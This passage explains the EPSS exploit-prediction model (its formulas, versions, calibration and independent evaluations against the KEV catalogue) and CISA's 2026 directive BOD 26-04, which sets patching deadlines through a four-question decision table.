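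EPSS's daily scores leave out what the sensors have just detected, even though recent attacks on a flaw are a strong sign of more to come. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a commercial reason and a statistical one. Some partners sell their attack data, and a free score that rose whenever their sensors detected an attack would reveal that data. Also, when FIRST tried including past attacks, the model relied on them so heavily that it gave very low scores to every flaw without a recorded attack, even though the sensors might have missed one. The model still gets some information about past attacks from the KEV variable. FIRST tells users who have evidence of an attack to follow that evidence instead of the score.

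### The 2019 formula

The first version of EPSS was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. The researchers began with 3,587 candidate variables. They dropped those that were very rare or never occurred with an exploited flaw, and experts removed others that might reflect quirks of the data, which left 53. The researchers then used elastic net regression, a statistical method that penalizes large weights and so pushes out weak variables, to help find the 16 that best balanced accuracy and simplicity.

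| Input | Weight |
|---|---|
| Vendor | Microsoft 2.44, IBM 2.07, Adobe 1.91, HP 1.62, Apache 1.10, Google −0.89, Apple −1.92 |
| Attack code | In an attack toolkit 2.00, published as a demonstration 1.50 |
| Description | Code execution 0.57, remote 0.23, denial of service 0.22, web 0.06, memory corruption −0.20, local −0.63 |
| References | 1.01 × ln(number of references + 1) |

To score a flaw, a user starts at −6.18 and adds the weights of everything that applies. The total is the log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. A second formula, the logistic function, converts it to a probability:

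Probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

Jacobs and colleagues worked through the example of BlueKeep, a flaw in Microsoft's Remote Desktop that lets an attacker run code remotely. Attack code was available as a demonstration and in a toolkit. The CVE record had 10 references, which contributed 1.01 × ln(11) = 2.42.

Log odds = −6.18 + 2.44 + 2.00 + 1.50 + 2.42 + 0.57 + 0.23 = 2.98

Probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.98)) = 95%

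Without any attack code, the log odds would be −0.52 and the probability 37%. With the attack code but Apple as the vendor instead of Microsoft, the probability would be 20%.

A vendor's weight depends on how many of its flaws are catalogued as well as how many attackers use, so it does not measure how secure the company's products are. Google's weight is negative partly because the company works closely with the CVE programme and so has a very large number of catalogued flaws, few of which attackers use. A company that catalogued fewer of its minor flaws could get a higher weight with the same number of attacks.

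### Boosted decision trees

In the 2019 formula, published demonstration code adds 1.50 to a flaw's log odds of exploitation, whatever its other features. But the effect of public code may depend on those features. Suppose attackers exploit 1% of flaws that have no public code and require local access, 3% of flaws that have public code or allow remote access but not both, and 30% of flaws with both. A regression that fitted the other groups exactly would add the two effects in log odds and predict about 9% for flaws with both, instead of 30%. Statisticians can add a term for each such combination, but with more than a thousand variables there are far too many combinations to try by hand.

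Version 2 therefore replaced the regression with boosted decision trees, using a program called XGBoost. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether attack code is public and, if so, whether an attacker can use it remotely. The answers place each flaw in a group with its own estimate, so flaws with both features can get 30% without changing the estimates for other flaws.

A single tree makes crude predictions. Boosting improves them by training a second tree on the errors of the first, a third on the errors that remain, and so on, then adding up the results. Version 3 used 65 rounds of boosting, with up to 20 successive questions in each tree. It applied only 11% of each correction, which makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. Jacobs and colleagues also tried a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models,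 but it did slightly worse.

To choose settings like these, EPSS's developers split the CVEs into five groups and, for each group, tested a model trained on the other four. They then trained the final version 3 model on data from November 2021 to October 2022, made forecasts for 1 December 2022 and checked which flaws attackers tried to exploit over the next 30 days. Testing on later data matters because defenders use the model to predict future attacks, which may differ from those in its training data.

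The larger model was more accurate but harder to explain. In 2019 a user could see why BlueKeep scored 95%, while a version 3 score depends on many branches in many decision trees. Users also could no longer score a flaw themselves. The spreadsheet had let them score one that was still secret, but the central system scores only published CVEs.

### Turning the output into a probability

The builders still have to calibrate the trees' raw output. This is complicated because, according to FIRST, the trees learn from the number of days with attacks in a 30-day period, while the published score is the chance of at least one such day.

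FIRST has found that attacks come in bursts, which lowers the chance of seeing any attack in a 30-day period. If attacks on different days were independent, a 1% chance per day would give 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26% over 30 days. If attacks always came in ten-day runs, the same average number of attack days would be concentrated in far fewer periods, and the 30-day chance would be about 3%. FIRST's explanation does not include the formula it uses to convert daily chances into 30-day ones.

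The usual way to correct a model's probabilities is to compare its output with outcomes left out of its training data. Suppose 2,000 flaws have a raw output of about 0.30, and sensors later record attempts to exploit 400 of them. The builders would then convert 0.30 to 0.20. Repeating this across the whole range produces a curve that converts any raw output into an observed frequency. As long as the curve never slopes downwards, the correction never reverses the ranking of two flaws.

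Jacobs and colleagues compared version 3's forecasts with outcomes and found that they matched closely. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 has a better calibration process but does not name the method. The model makes a forecast for every CVE, which gives its builders hundreds of thousands of cases each month. Few of these forecasts are high, so the builders can check high probabilities less precisely than low ones.

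The probabilities also depend on what the sensors record. When version 4 added thousands of flaws used in malware and ransomware, the number of flaws above a given score changed, which Empirical Security's *EPSS* attributes largely to the new data. A flaw's score could therefore rise because a new partner began supplying data, even if attackers did nothing different.

A new model can cause similar jumps. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* shows one flaw rising from 0.04% to 0.71% on 15 June 2026, the day version 5 came out. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-9513* shows another falling from 4.84% to 1.06% the same day. The new model is a more likely explanation than important news about both flaws on one day. A company that patched everything above 2% would have dropped the second flaw from its list that day.

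### Five versions

| Version | First scores | Forecast period | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2021 | 12 months from publication | Regression with 16 inputs |
| 2 | February 2022 | Next 30 days | Boosted trees with 1,164 inputs, updated daily |
| 3 | March 2023 | Next 30 days | 1,477 inputs and more attack data |
| 4 | March 2025 | Next 30 days | Attack data from malware and individual computers |
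| 5 | June 2026 | Next 30 days | Better detection of attack code, new calibration |

FIRST expected to retrain the model at least twice a year, but two years passed between versions 3 and 4, and version 3 became slightly less accurate in the meantime. Version 4 added mentions from hundreds of websites and reports from HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes. It also merged weakness types into 22 categories and dropped sources that had stopped updating.

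The model had relied on the NVD for vendor names, weakness types and CVSS metrics, and version 4 also began to use the CVE records themselves as a backup. In April 2026, as CIS's *Security Stagflation* reports, the NVD started to prioritize flaws in KEV and in software that the federal government uses. This made the backup more important, because other flaws may now wait longer for the details that EPSS needs.

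Empirical Security (2026) announced version 5 of EPSS in May, after Anthropic's security teams had recommended EPSS as a way to cope with a surge in flaws found by AI. The company said it had trained the model partly with that surge in mind. The builders improved the program that searches for published attack code and sorts it by type, and they changed how the model learns to rank flaws. By the company's own measure, version 5 ranks flaws 23% better than version 4.

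### Who runs EPSS and what is secret

In early 2020 Jay Jacobs and Sasha Romanosky, two of the original researchers, started a working group at FIRST that grew to more than 170 members. Cyentia hosted the system for several years. The model is now trained and the infrastructure provided by Empirical Security, where three of the 2019 paper's five authors work. FIRST still publishes the scores for free. The working group has become a "User" group, which, according to FIRST's *What is EPSS?*, helps people apply the scores and gives them a place to criticize the system.

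Empirical Security, which maintains the free EPSS forecast, also sells hourly updates, support for older versions and a separate model called Foundation. According to the company's *Empirical Foundation*, that model combines EPSS with the live attack data that EPSS leaves out. The company therefore has a paid alternative to promote, and excluding recent attacks from EPSS, whatever its statistical merits, helps to distinguish the two products.

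Outsiders have never had access to the attack records. In 2019 they could see the formula and calculate every score, but they could not refit the weights. Under its published policy, FIRST now shares the scores but not the data, model or code, citing agreements with commercial partners and the system's complexity. Independent researchers can download the daily scores and test them against their own attack records, but they cannot rerun the training or check whether a recorded attempt was real. The newest peer-reviewed paper in FIRST's *EPSS Research and Presentations* describes version 3.

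## How EPSS was tested and where it misleads

Jacobs and colleagues ran the fullest published test of EPSS, on version 3. They trained the model on data up to October 2022 and tested it on the exploitation attempts that sensors recorded that December. Attackers tried to exploit about 4% of all published flaws that month, which is the base rate for the results below.

### Equal coverage for less patching

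Jacobs and colleagues compared the common rule of patching every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more to an EPSS rule that covered the same share of exploited flaws. Empirical Security made the same comparison for EPSS version 4 in 2025. Effort is the share of all flaws in the comparison that a rule selects for patching.

| Test | Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3 | CVSS 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% | about 6% |
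| Version 3 | EPSS 8.8% or more | 7.3% | about 82% | about 46% |
| Version 4 | CVSS 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| Version 4 | EPSS, equal coverage | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

The efficiencies for version 3 were calculated from the paper's counts of selected and exploited flaws. In both tests the EPSS rule needed about an eighth as much patching. For version 3, that meant just under 14,000 flaws instead of about 110,000. The two tests used different months and attack records, so the lower coverage in the second does not mean that either score got worse.

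EPSS also did better than CVSS when the amount of patching was the same. At about 28,000 patches, a CVSS rule covered 33.5% of the exploited flaws, version 2 of EPSS covered 69.9%, and version 3 covered 90.4%.

These tests were easier than forecasting attacks on new flaws. Most of the flaws that Jacobs and colleagues scored in December had also been in the training data, so the model could learn from the previous year's attacks on the same flaws. This is a reasonable test for a company with a backlog of old flaws, especially as Cyentia found that 38% of exploitation attempts target flaws more than ten years old, but it is weaker evidence of how well EPSS scores a flaw published last week. The effort measure also counts each CVE once, whether a company has the flaw on one machine or ten thousand.

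### Ranking scores for five versions

A comparison at one threshold shows how well a model works for one patching rule. To compare whole rankings, Jacobs and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the average of the efficiencies calculated at each exploited flaw, going down the list from the highest score. If the only exploited flaws are in first and fourth place, the efficiencies are 100% and 50%, and the average is 75%, or 0.75. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random one gets about the base rate.

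On the December 2022 data, version 1 of EPSS scored 0.30, version 2 scored 0.43 and version 3 scored 0.78. CVSS scored 0.051, barely above the 0.04 expected from guessing.

Empirical Security reports that version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data from 4 May 2026. Random guessing would score about 0.025. The company says only that the measure gives higher scores to models that rank exploited flaws above the others. It may be the area under the precision-recall curve, because guessing would score 0.025 on that measure if attackers exploited about one flaw in 40. The developers measured the improvement themselves, on data that outsiders cannot see, and reported it for a single date. Version 5 is not necessarily worse than version 3, which scored 0.78, because the flaws, the sensors and the base rate had all changed.

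None of these figures measures calibration, because they depend only on the order of the flaws.

### The evidence on calibration

For version 3, Jacobs and colleagues published a calibration plot and a Brier score of 0.0162. They called the score very low and treated it as a measure of calibration alone, although it also reflects discrimination. Version 3 did much better than giving every flaw the base rate of 4%, which would have scored 0.039, or giving every flaw 0%, which would have scored 0.041. But its score is compatible with probabilities that are typically off by as much as 13 percentage points (the square root of 0.0162), which would be a large error when the average probability is 4%.

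The plot is better evidence. Researchers group flaws with similar forecasts and plot the share of each group that attackers went on to exploit. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie on a diagonal line. Version 3's points lay very close to it, though this result comes from a single month.

Less is public about the later versions. Empirical Security's *Probability and Prediction* shows a calibration plot for version 4, which covered more than 250,000 flaws, but no numerical measure of the error. The company's announcement of version 5 gives no calibration figures either. The claim that EPSS produces calibrated probabilities therefore depends on its developers' plots, although outsiders have tested its rankings against other records of attacks.

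Calibration over the whole catalogue can also hide errors in parts of it. Suppose 1,000 flaws each score 5% and attackers exploit 50 of them, so a calibration plot for all 1,000 would show no error. If 100 of the flaws are in network cameras and attackers exploit 30 of those, the score was far too low for cameras and too high for everything else.

Users can also misread a threshold as a forecast. In the version 3 test, attackers exploited 78.5% of the flaws that scored 36% or more. This doesn't show that the scores were too low, because many flaws in that group scored far above 36%. A flaw that scored exactly 36% should still have about a 36% chance of being exploited.

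### CVSS and EPSS on a fixed budget

Researchers without the sensor data need another outcome label, and most use the KEV catalogue. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) used it in *Ties at the Top* to compare CVSS with version 4 of EPSS. They assumed a security team could investigate only 5% of new flaws. They reconstructed both scores for each flaw as of 30 days after its publication and excluded any flaw already in KEV by then. They then counted how many flaws in each score's top 5% entered KEV in the following 180 days.

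| Flaws published | Places on each list | Later added to KEV | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 (possible range 3 to 9) | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 (possible range 1 to 5) | 3 |

The ranges come from ties in CVSS scores. In the 2025 group, only 241 flaws scored above 9.8, and 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8 for the other 1,678 places. Martinuz and Ceravolo filled those places with the flaws published earliest. The most favorable choice would have raised CVSS from 5 to 9, still well short of EPSS's 16. In the 2026 group, which score does better depends on how ties are broken. EPSS has many more possible values, so only a handful of flaws tied at its cutoff, and they could not change its totals.

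In 2025, EPSS alone caught 14 flaws and CVSS alone caught 3. If the two scores were equally good and the flaws were independent of each other, a split at least that lopsided would happen about one time in 80. Martinuz and Ceravolo did not run significance tests, because the flaws may well be related. The 2026 group has too few cases to show which score is better.

The study also found that the CVSS result depended on who had assigned the scores. Software vendors and other outside organizations had supplied most of them. When the researchers excluded those scores, CVSS caught one flaw in the first group and none in the second.

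EPSS scored much lower here than in its developers' tests. It covered 40% of the exploited flaws with 5% effort and 0.83% efficiency, whereas version 3 had covered 82% with 7.3% effort and 46% efficiency. Much of the fall in efficiency comes from the lower base rate, since only about one flaw in 1,000 later entered KEV. The task was also different, because all the flaws were new and the outcome was a government listing instead of a sensor detection. Far fewer than half of a company's EPSS-selected patches would therefore stop attacks that would make it into KEV.

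### What the sensors miss

The best-known case against EPSS is Jonathan Spring's *Probably Don't Rely on EPSS Yet* (2022), published by CERT/CC, the Software Engineering Institute's centre for coordinating responses to software flaws. Spring, who had earlier criticized the arithmetic of CVSS, was a member of the EPSS working group and was writing about version 2. The main objection was that "exploited in the wild" covered less than it suggested. EPSS counted a CVE as exploited only if an intrusion detection system at a customer of AlienVault or Fortinet had matched network traffic to the signature of a known attack. Only about 10% of CVEs had such a signature, so attacks on the rest could not be counted.

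EPSS is subject to detection bias because its labels depend on how visible an attack is as well as on whether it happens. Suppose two flaws each have a 20% chance of exploitation in the next 30 days. Criminals attack the first by trying every address on the internet, and sensors detect these attacks 90% of the time. Spies use the second against a few chosen targets, and sensors detect this 10% of the time. A model perfectly calibrated to the sensor records will give the first flaw 18% and the second 2%. Testing the model against sensor records will not reveal the problem, because they omit the same kinds of attacks as the training data.

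EPSS can also overstate the danger of a flaw. According to Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to EPSS*, scanning for a flaw would probably count as a detection for EPSS but does not count as exploitation for KEV. A high EPSS score can therefore reflect widespread, indiscriminate probing that harms few people.

Spring guessed that the sensors best represented ordinary offices, probably medium-sized, English-speaking and in North America. EPSS often gave low scores to flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting in internet-connected devices. Spring advised against relying on EPSS for industrial and hospital equipment, and recommended that other organizations check it against their own records first.

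The developers have since answered part of this criticism. By late 2023 the data came from seven partners, according to Cyentia Institute's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?*, and version 4 widened the data further. Jacobs and colleagues accept that their sensors have gaps, but think it plausible that the data are "representative of all mass exploitation activity". Because that claim covers only mass exploitation, it should reassure a retailer more than a defence ministry.

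Spring's complaint about secrecy is still valid. Even members of the working group generally could not see the data or code, and they had no formal power to oversee the model. Spring considered the published performance measures fairly good, but when the scores do not match another list of attacks, nobody outside the project can tell whether the model forecast poorly or the sensors missed an attack.

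Jacobs and colleagues mention that attackers could also exploit EPSS itself, either by planting misleading material on GitHub or Twitter, both of which the model used, or by switching to low-scoring flaws because defenders leave those unpatched. They knew of no evidence that attackers had done either.

### Exploited flaws with low scores

Koscinski and colleagues looked up the EPSS history of all 1,226 flaws then in KEV, using the score at the start of each month from May 2021 to December 2024. Only 19.9% had ever reached 50% before being added to the catalogue, and 8.3% had reached 90%. Another 22.4% had no score beforehand. The researchers concluded that EPSS underperforms as a predictor of real attacks.

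The missing scores are a real limitation, because attackers sometimes use a flaw before it has a published CVE, which EPSS needs to score it. SCADA StrangeLove's *EPSS, KEV, and the Joy of Predicting the Past* (2025) also found missing scores. Only about 83% of the 245 flaws added to KEV in 2025 had a score when defenders had to decide what to do.

The low scores are harder to interpret, because even a perfectly calibrated model gives low probabilities to many flaws that attackers later use. Suppose 100,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of exploitation and 1,000 each have a 50% chance. Attackers will exploit about 1,000 flaws from the first group and 500 from the second, so about two thirds of the exploited flaws will have scored 1%, even though the scores were well calibrated. A study that starts from a list of exploited flaws cannot test calibration, because it leaves out the flaws with the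 same scores that nobody attacked.

KEV can be used to test EPSS's coverage, which is lower there than against data from EPSS's own sensors. Parla (2024), in *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, studied 250 flaws added to KEV between March 2023 and July 2024. More than two thirds scored below 36% just before they were added, compared with 32% of exploited flaws in the developers' test of version 3.

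Parla's results also show that EPSS did better on older flaws than on newer ones. Of the 90 flaws with a CVSS score of 9 or more, 33 dated from 2022 or earlier, and all but two of these had high EPSS scores before they were listed in KEV. Of the 57 newer ones, 42 had consistently low scores, mostly in single digits. Some of the high scores for older flaws came long after attacks began. A flaw in the data-processing program Apache Flink had scored 90% for more than a year when it entered KEV in May 2024, but a security company had reported widespread attacks on it in the winter of 2020–21.

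Cyentia replies that a KEV entry records past exploitation, while EPSS forecasts exploitation over the next month. Just under 100 flaws in KEV had appeared in the sensor data at some time but did not appear in September 2023, so low scores for them could have been correct. Cyentia also found that low-scoring flaws in KEV were more likely to require local access or existing privileges, or to have no public attack code. These points explain many of the disagreements, but they also reveal a blind spot, because attackers who have already broken into a network often use flaws that require local access, and sensors at the edge of the network are unlikely to detect this.

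The two records differ greatly. In the version 3 test, KEV contained only 5.9% of the flaws that sensors recorded attempts on in December 2022, and sensors recorded no attempts that month on almost half of the flaws in KEV. Neither is a complete list of attacks. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) counts 1,513 flaws in KEV and 4,599 in a similar list from the security company VulnCheck, while sensors record attempts on thousands more each month.

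Empirical Security objects when people say that "EPSS failed to predict" a particular attack, because a single event cannot show whether a probability was right. That argument does not extend to a whole class of flaws. If sensors rarely detect attacks on hospital equipment, the scores for that equipment will be too low month after month, and a hospital that follows them will keep leaving the same kinds of flaws unpatched.

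### Warnings that come late

An EPSS score is most useful before anyone knows that a flaw is being attacked, but studies by security companies suggest that scores often rise afterwards. Barracuda's *The KEV gap* (2026) found that EPSS gave an early warning for only about one KEV flaw in five, although the warning came 201 days ahead on average. Another 23% of the flaws never reached a score of 10%. Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* examined 22 of the 122 flaws added to KEV between October 2025 and March 2026, and found that the median change in score was 121 times larger after listing than before.

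Some of that rise is circular, because EPSS uses KEV membership as an input. When the government adds a flaw to KEV, the score tends to rise even if attackers have done nothing new. Parla describes a similar effect in version 2's scores for Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging program Log4j. The score fell by more than 30 percentage points after someone removed the attack code from the Metasploit toolkit, and recovered about 25 days later when the code returned. The flaw had not changed, and people were still publishing new versions of the attack elsewhere.

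*Ties at the Top* offers a partial answer. It excluded every flaw already in KEV when its lists were made, so EPSS could not have identified those 16 flaws by copying the catalogue. One flaw in the study, CVE-2025-68613, scored 3.5% a week after publication and 63.8% at 30 days, and entered KEV almost two months later. EPSS identified these flaws before KEV listed them, but attacks may have begun even earlier, because a KEV date records only when the government listed a flaw.

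A late rise in the EPSS score does little harm to a team that follows FIRST's advice to put evidence of attacks ahead of the score. But a team that patches by EPSS threshold alone will sometimes still be waiting for the score to rise after security news sites have reported attacks.

### From monthly scores to a longer record

EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the next 30 days. It does not estimate whether they have already used it. In the NIST paper *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, Mell and Spring (2025) proposed a metric called LEV, which estimates past use by combining a flaw's earlier EPSS scores.

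Take a flaw that scores 2% in each of twelve 30-day windows, or about a year. Its chance of getting through the first window without an attack is 0.98, and its chance of getting through the first two is 0.98 × 0.98. Over all twelve:

Chance of at least one attack = 1 − 0.98¹² = 0.215

So a steady 2% a month becomes about 21% over the year. When the scores vary, the general formula is

LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

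where each p is the EPSS score at the start of a window. Mell and Spring give the example of a flaw in a WordPress plugin whose score never went above 16% in any of the 20 windows they used. Its LEV was 70%.

The multiplication assumes that the windows are independent, so that a flaw with a 2% score still has a 2% chance of attack after eleven months without one. Suppose 1,000 flaws score 2% every month, and attackers exploit 20 of them each month. If they pick 20 at random each month, they will have exploited about 215 different flaws by the end of the year, as the formula predicts. If they exploit the same 20 all year, the total is 20. The monthly scores are perfectly calibrated in both cases, but in the second, LEV overstates the number of exploited flaws more than tenfold.

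Mell and Spring argue that LEV is a lower bound because EPSS does not use the sensors' record of past attacks, so its scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used. But when attackers keep returning to the same 20 of 1,000 flaws, the scores are too low for those 20 and too high for the other 980, and LEV compounds that overestimate every month. FIRST's finding that attacks come in bursts suggests that real attackers behave at least partly like this. Mell and Spring do acknowledge that wrongly assuming independence could cause errors.

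Mell and Spring's own totals also cast doubt on the lower bound. Their formula implies that attackers had exploited at least 14.6% of about 274,000 CVEs, while Cyentia reports that sensors have recorded attempts on only about 6%. Mell and Spring warn that the older scores are less accurate. The formula also treats version 1's 12-month probabilities as if they covered 30 days. For the 66,125 CVEs published since version 3 came out, the estimate was a more plausible 1.5%.

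Jacobs and colleagues suggest similar arithmetic for a machine with several flaws. If a machine had 50 independent flaws at 2% each, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. But because EPSS counts attempts anywhere, the chance of an attack on that machine could be far lower.

Mell and Spring could not measure LEV's accuracy because no public dataset records when attackers first used each flaw, and they asked companies to share such data. They found that a list of all flaws with a LEV of 10% or more would include less than 60% of KEV. They therefore recommend LEV as a supplement to KEV and suggest ranking each flaw by the highest of three numbers: its EPSS score, its LEV and, if it is in KEV, 100%. This may produce a sensible patching list, but the combined number is not the probability of any one event, because it mixes attacks that may already have happened with attacks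 expected in the next 30 days.

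## The 2026 US patching directive and its decision categories

On 10 June 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which runs KEV, issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on prioritizing patches. Under the directive, a federal agency answers four questions, each with two possible answers, about a flaw and the machine it is on, then uses a table to find the deadline for fixing the flaw. The method uses neither a severity score nor a probability.

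CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) binds civilian executive-branch agencies. It exempts national security systems and some systems that the Department of War and the intelligence agencies operate. Agencies must start meeting all its deadlines by 7 December. The directive does not bind contractors directly, but Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog, reports that agencies must check whether their contracts need changing. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules compulsory for providers from 7 December.

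The directive revoked two older ones. The first, from 2019, had made agencies prioritize flaws on internet-facing systems by CVSS severity. The second, from 2021, created KEV, which continues, and set deadlines for fixing every flaw in it. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) gives these deadlines as 14 days for recent flaws and six months for older ones, regardless of which machine they were on. CISA sometimes set much shorter deadlines, for reasons that runZero, a security company whose head of research used to run CISA's vulnerability response section, found "a little mysterious".

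### Four questions and sixteen combinations

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines the four questions:

- Exposure: can untrusted outsiders reach the machine over a public network such as the internet?
- Known exploitation: is the flaw in KEV?
- Automation: can attackers reliably automate the first four steps of an attack, from finding targets to exploiting the flaw?
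- Technical impact: does a successful attack give total control of the software (or reveal everything on the system), or only partial control?

Agencies assess exposure themselves, and CISA publishes answers to the other three questions. Technical impact is a judgement of severity. The other answers are evidence about likelihood, so the table combines severity and likelihood without assigning a number to either.

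| Flaw and machine | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
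| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |

The forensic check is a search for signs that attackers have already broken in, since a patch rarely removes attackers who are already inside. A deadline can change when one of the answers changes. For example, taking a machine off the internet lengthens the deadline for six of the eight combinations of the other answers.

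A score that adds fixed points for each answer could not reproduce the table. On an internal machine, a KEV flaw that gives partial control and is not automatable is more urgent than a flaw outside KEV that gives total control and is automatable, at 14 days against 60. On an exposed machine the order reverses, with 3 days for the flaw outside KEV and 14 for the KEV flaw. Fixed points for exposure would raise both scores by the same amount, so they could never reverse the order.

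### Where the rule departs from CVSS

Suppose a flaw with a CVSS score of 9.8 is on an internal payroll server. It is not in KEV, attackers could automate the attack, and success would give them total control. The agency has 60 days to fix it. If attackers could not automate the attack, the agency could wait for the next major upgrade.

Anderson (2026) describes five flaws in Juniper's network software that are rated only 5.3, or Medium, although all five are in KEV. When one of them is on an exposed device and gives partial control, the agency has three days to fix it if attackers can automate the attack and 14 days if they can't. If the agency instead patched only flaws that score 7 or more, it would fix the payroll server and skip the Juniper device. Attackers can also combine the five flaws to run code without logging in, a danger that the individual scores don't reflect.

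A flaw in Citrix NetScaler, a gateway between the internet and an organization's network, shows how a deadline can change. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, Citrix released a patch on 30 June 2026 and described the flaw as a memory fault that could make the device unstable. An agency relying on that description could reasonably have recorded partial control. If it had also judged that attackers could not automate the attack, its deadline under the table would have been 60 days, or 29 August. But on 14 August researchers showed that the flaw let attackers run code without logging in, which would have cut the deadline to three days. Attacks began soon afterwards. On 26 August CISA added the flaw to KEV, with a deadline of 29 August.

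The NetScaler flaw's CVSS score was 8.8, which is High but not Critical. On the same day, CISA gave agencies two weeks to fix an eleven-year-old Linux flaw that is useful only to an attacker who already has access to the machine. Attackers had used both flaws, so the difference in deadlines came from the other three questions.

According to Tenable, CISA tried the table at one large agency and found that only 1% of cases fell into the three-day category, while over 60% could wait for the next upgrade. These figures measure the effort the rule requires but not its coverage, because nobody has reported how many of the flaws that attackers later used were in that 1%.

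### The case for a decision instead of a number

CISA based the directive on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Jonathan Spring, the critic of both CVSS and EPSS, proposed with colleagues in 2019. SSVC's designers argued that a security team needs to know what to do about a flaw and how soon, and that a number does not provide this information. A team with a score of 7.8 still needs a rule for turning it into an action, usually a cut-off someone chose.

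SSVC therefore produces the action itself. An analyst answers a short series of questions, and a decision tree maps the answers to an outcome such as Track (patch on the normal schedule), Attend (patch sooner) or Act (patch as soon as possible). The answers stay in words, so the method avoids arithmetic on ordered categories. It is "stakeholder-specific" because a company that writes software and a hospital that runs it face different decisions and can use different trees.

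The decision categories help an agency explain its decisions. ComplianceHub.Wiki imagines an auditor asking why a fix took 45 days. A record showing that nobody could reach the machine from outside and that attackers could not automate the attack is a better answer than "It was only an 8.1", because the auditor can check those facts. A recent EPSS score is harder to justify this way.

A decision may also require less precision than a forecast. Suppose an agency would patch immediately if the chance of a break-in exceeded 0.2%. Estimates of 1% and 50% would then lead to the same action, so arguing over which is right would waste time. A few well-chosen facts may be enough to show that the chance is above that threshold.

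But CISA's version leaves out some important facts. Nucleus Security's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* lists the usual SSVC inputs, which include whether attack code is public and how much the system matters to the organization's mission and to people's well-being. The directive uses neither, although published attack code was the most informative group of inputs in version 3 of EPSS. It also gives a payroll server and a test machine the same deadline if the four answers match. In SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust welcomed the move away from CVSS but objected that the rule ignores whether attackers could use the machine to reach more powerful accounts. BeyondTrust sells products that control such accounts, but the objection is valid.

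### The probabilities behind the categories

The strongest objection to decision categories is that they hide probabilities someone still had to assume. Some of these are in the definitions. CERT/CC's definition of partial control includes attacks with "an importantly low stochastic opportunity for total control". If an attack gives total control 2% of the time, an analyst has to decide whether that is "importantly low", because the definition gives no figure. The automation question likewise depends on what counts as "reliably". On an exposed machine with a flaw outside KEV, changing that answer from no to yes cuts the deadline from 60 days to 14, or from 14 days to 3.

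According to the directive, CISA publishes its three answers for every CVE. But Patrick Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, reports that CISA's SSVC assessments cover only 45.8% of them, which leaves agencies to judge automation and impact for most flaws. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own answers. When answers are missing, FedRAMP tells cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they can't, which is a cautious default but still an assumption about likelihood.

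Even whether a machine is exposed can be disputed. runZero asks whether a machine behind a firewall becomes publicly exposed when someone discovers a flaw that could make the firewall let everyone through, but there is no sign that anyone has used the flaw.

The deadlines also rest on assumptions about probability. Suppose that fixing a flaw within three days instead of 60 costs an agency an extra $2,000 in overtime and disruption, and that a break-in would cost $1 million. Waiting makes financial sense only if the extra 57 days add less than 0.2 percentage points to the chance of a break-in. By allowing 60 days, CISA in effect judges the risk of waiting acceptable, but it has not published a probability that an agency could weigh against its own costs.

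A 60-day deadline, like a severity tier, can't be tested for calibration, but CISA could test the table by sorting flaws outside KEV into the four combinations of automation and impact, then counting how many in each group enter KEV within 60 days. If 5% of one group did and 0.1% of another, CISA could use those rates as forecasts for later flaws and check them against what happened. The table would then resemble one of the many small decision trees that EPSS combines. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA has promised a yearly "data-driven reassessment" of whether to shorten the deadlines, and these counts would be useful for it.

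### No role for EPSS

EPSS is not an input to the table, so its scores cannot change a deadline. CISA (2026) did not mention EPSS when it announced the directive. Neither Inside Privacy's summary of the accompanying guidance nor the law firm Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) mentions it.

If a flaw outside KEV gives attackers partial control of an exposed machine and they cannot automate the attack, an agency has 60 days to fix it, whether EPSS puts the chance of exploitation in the next month at 0.1% or 90%. If the other answers stay the same, the deadline shortens only when CISA adds the flaw to KEV. Wiley Rein notes that the guidance does not cover flaws that attackers are already using but CISA has not yet listed. The table partly makes up for this by giving agencies three days to fix any exposed, automatable flaw that allows total control,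 even if nobody has reported an attack.

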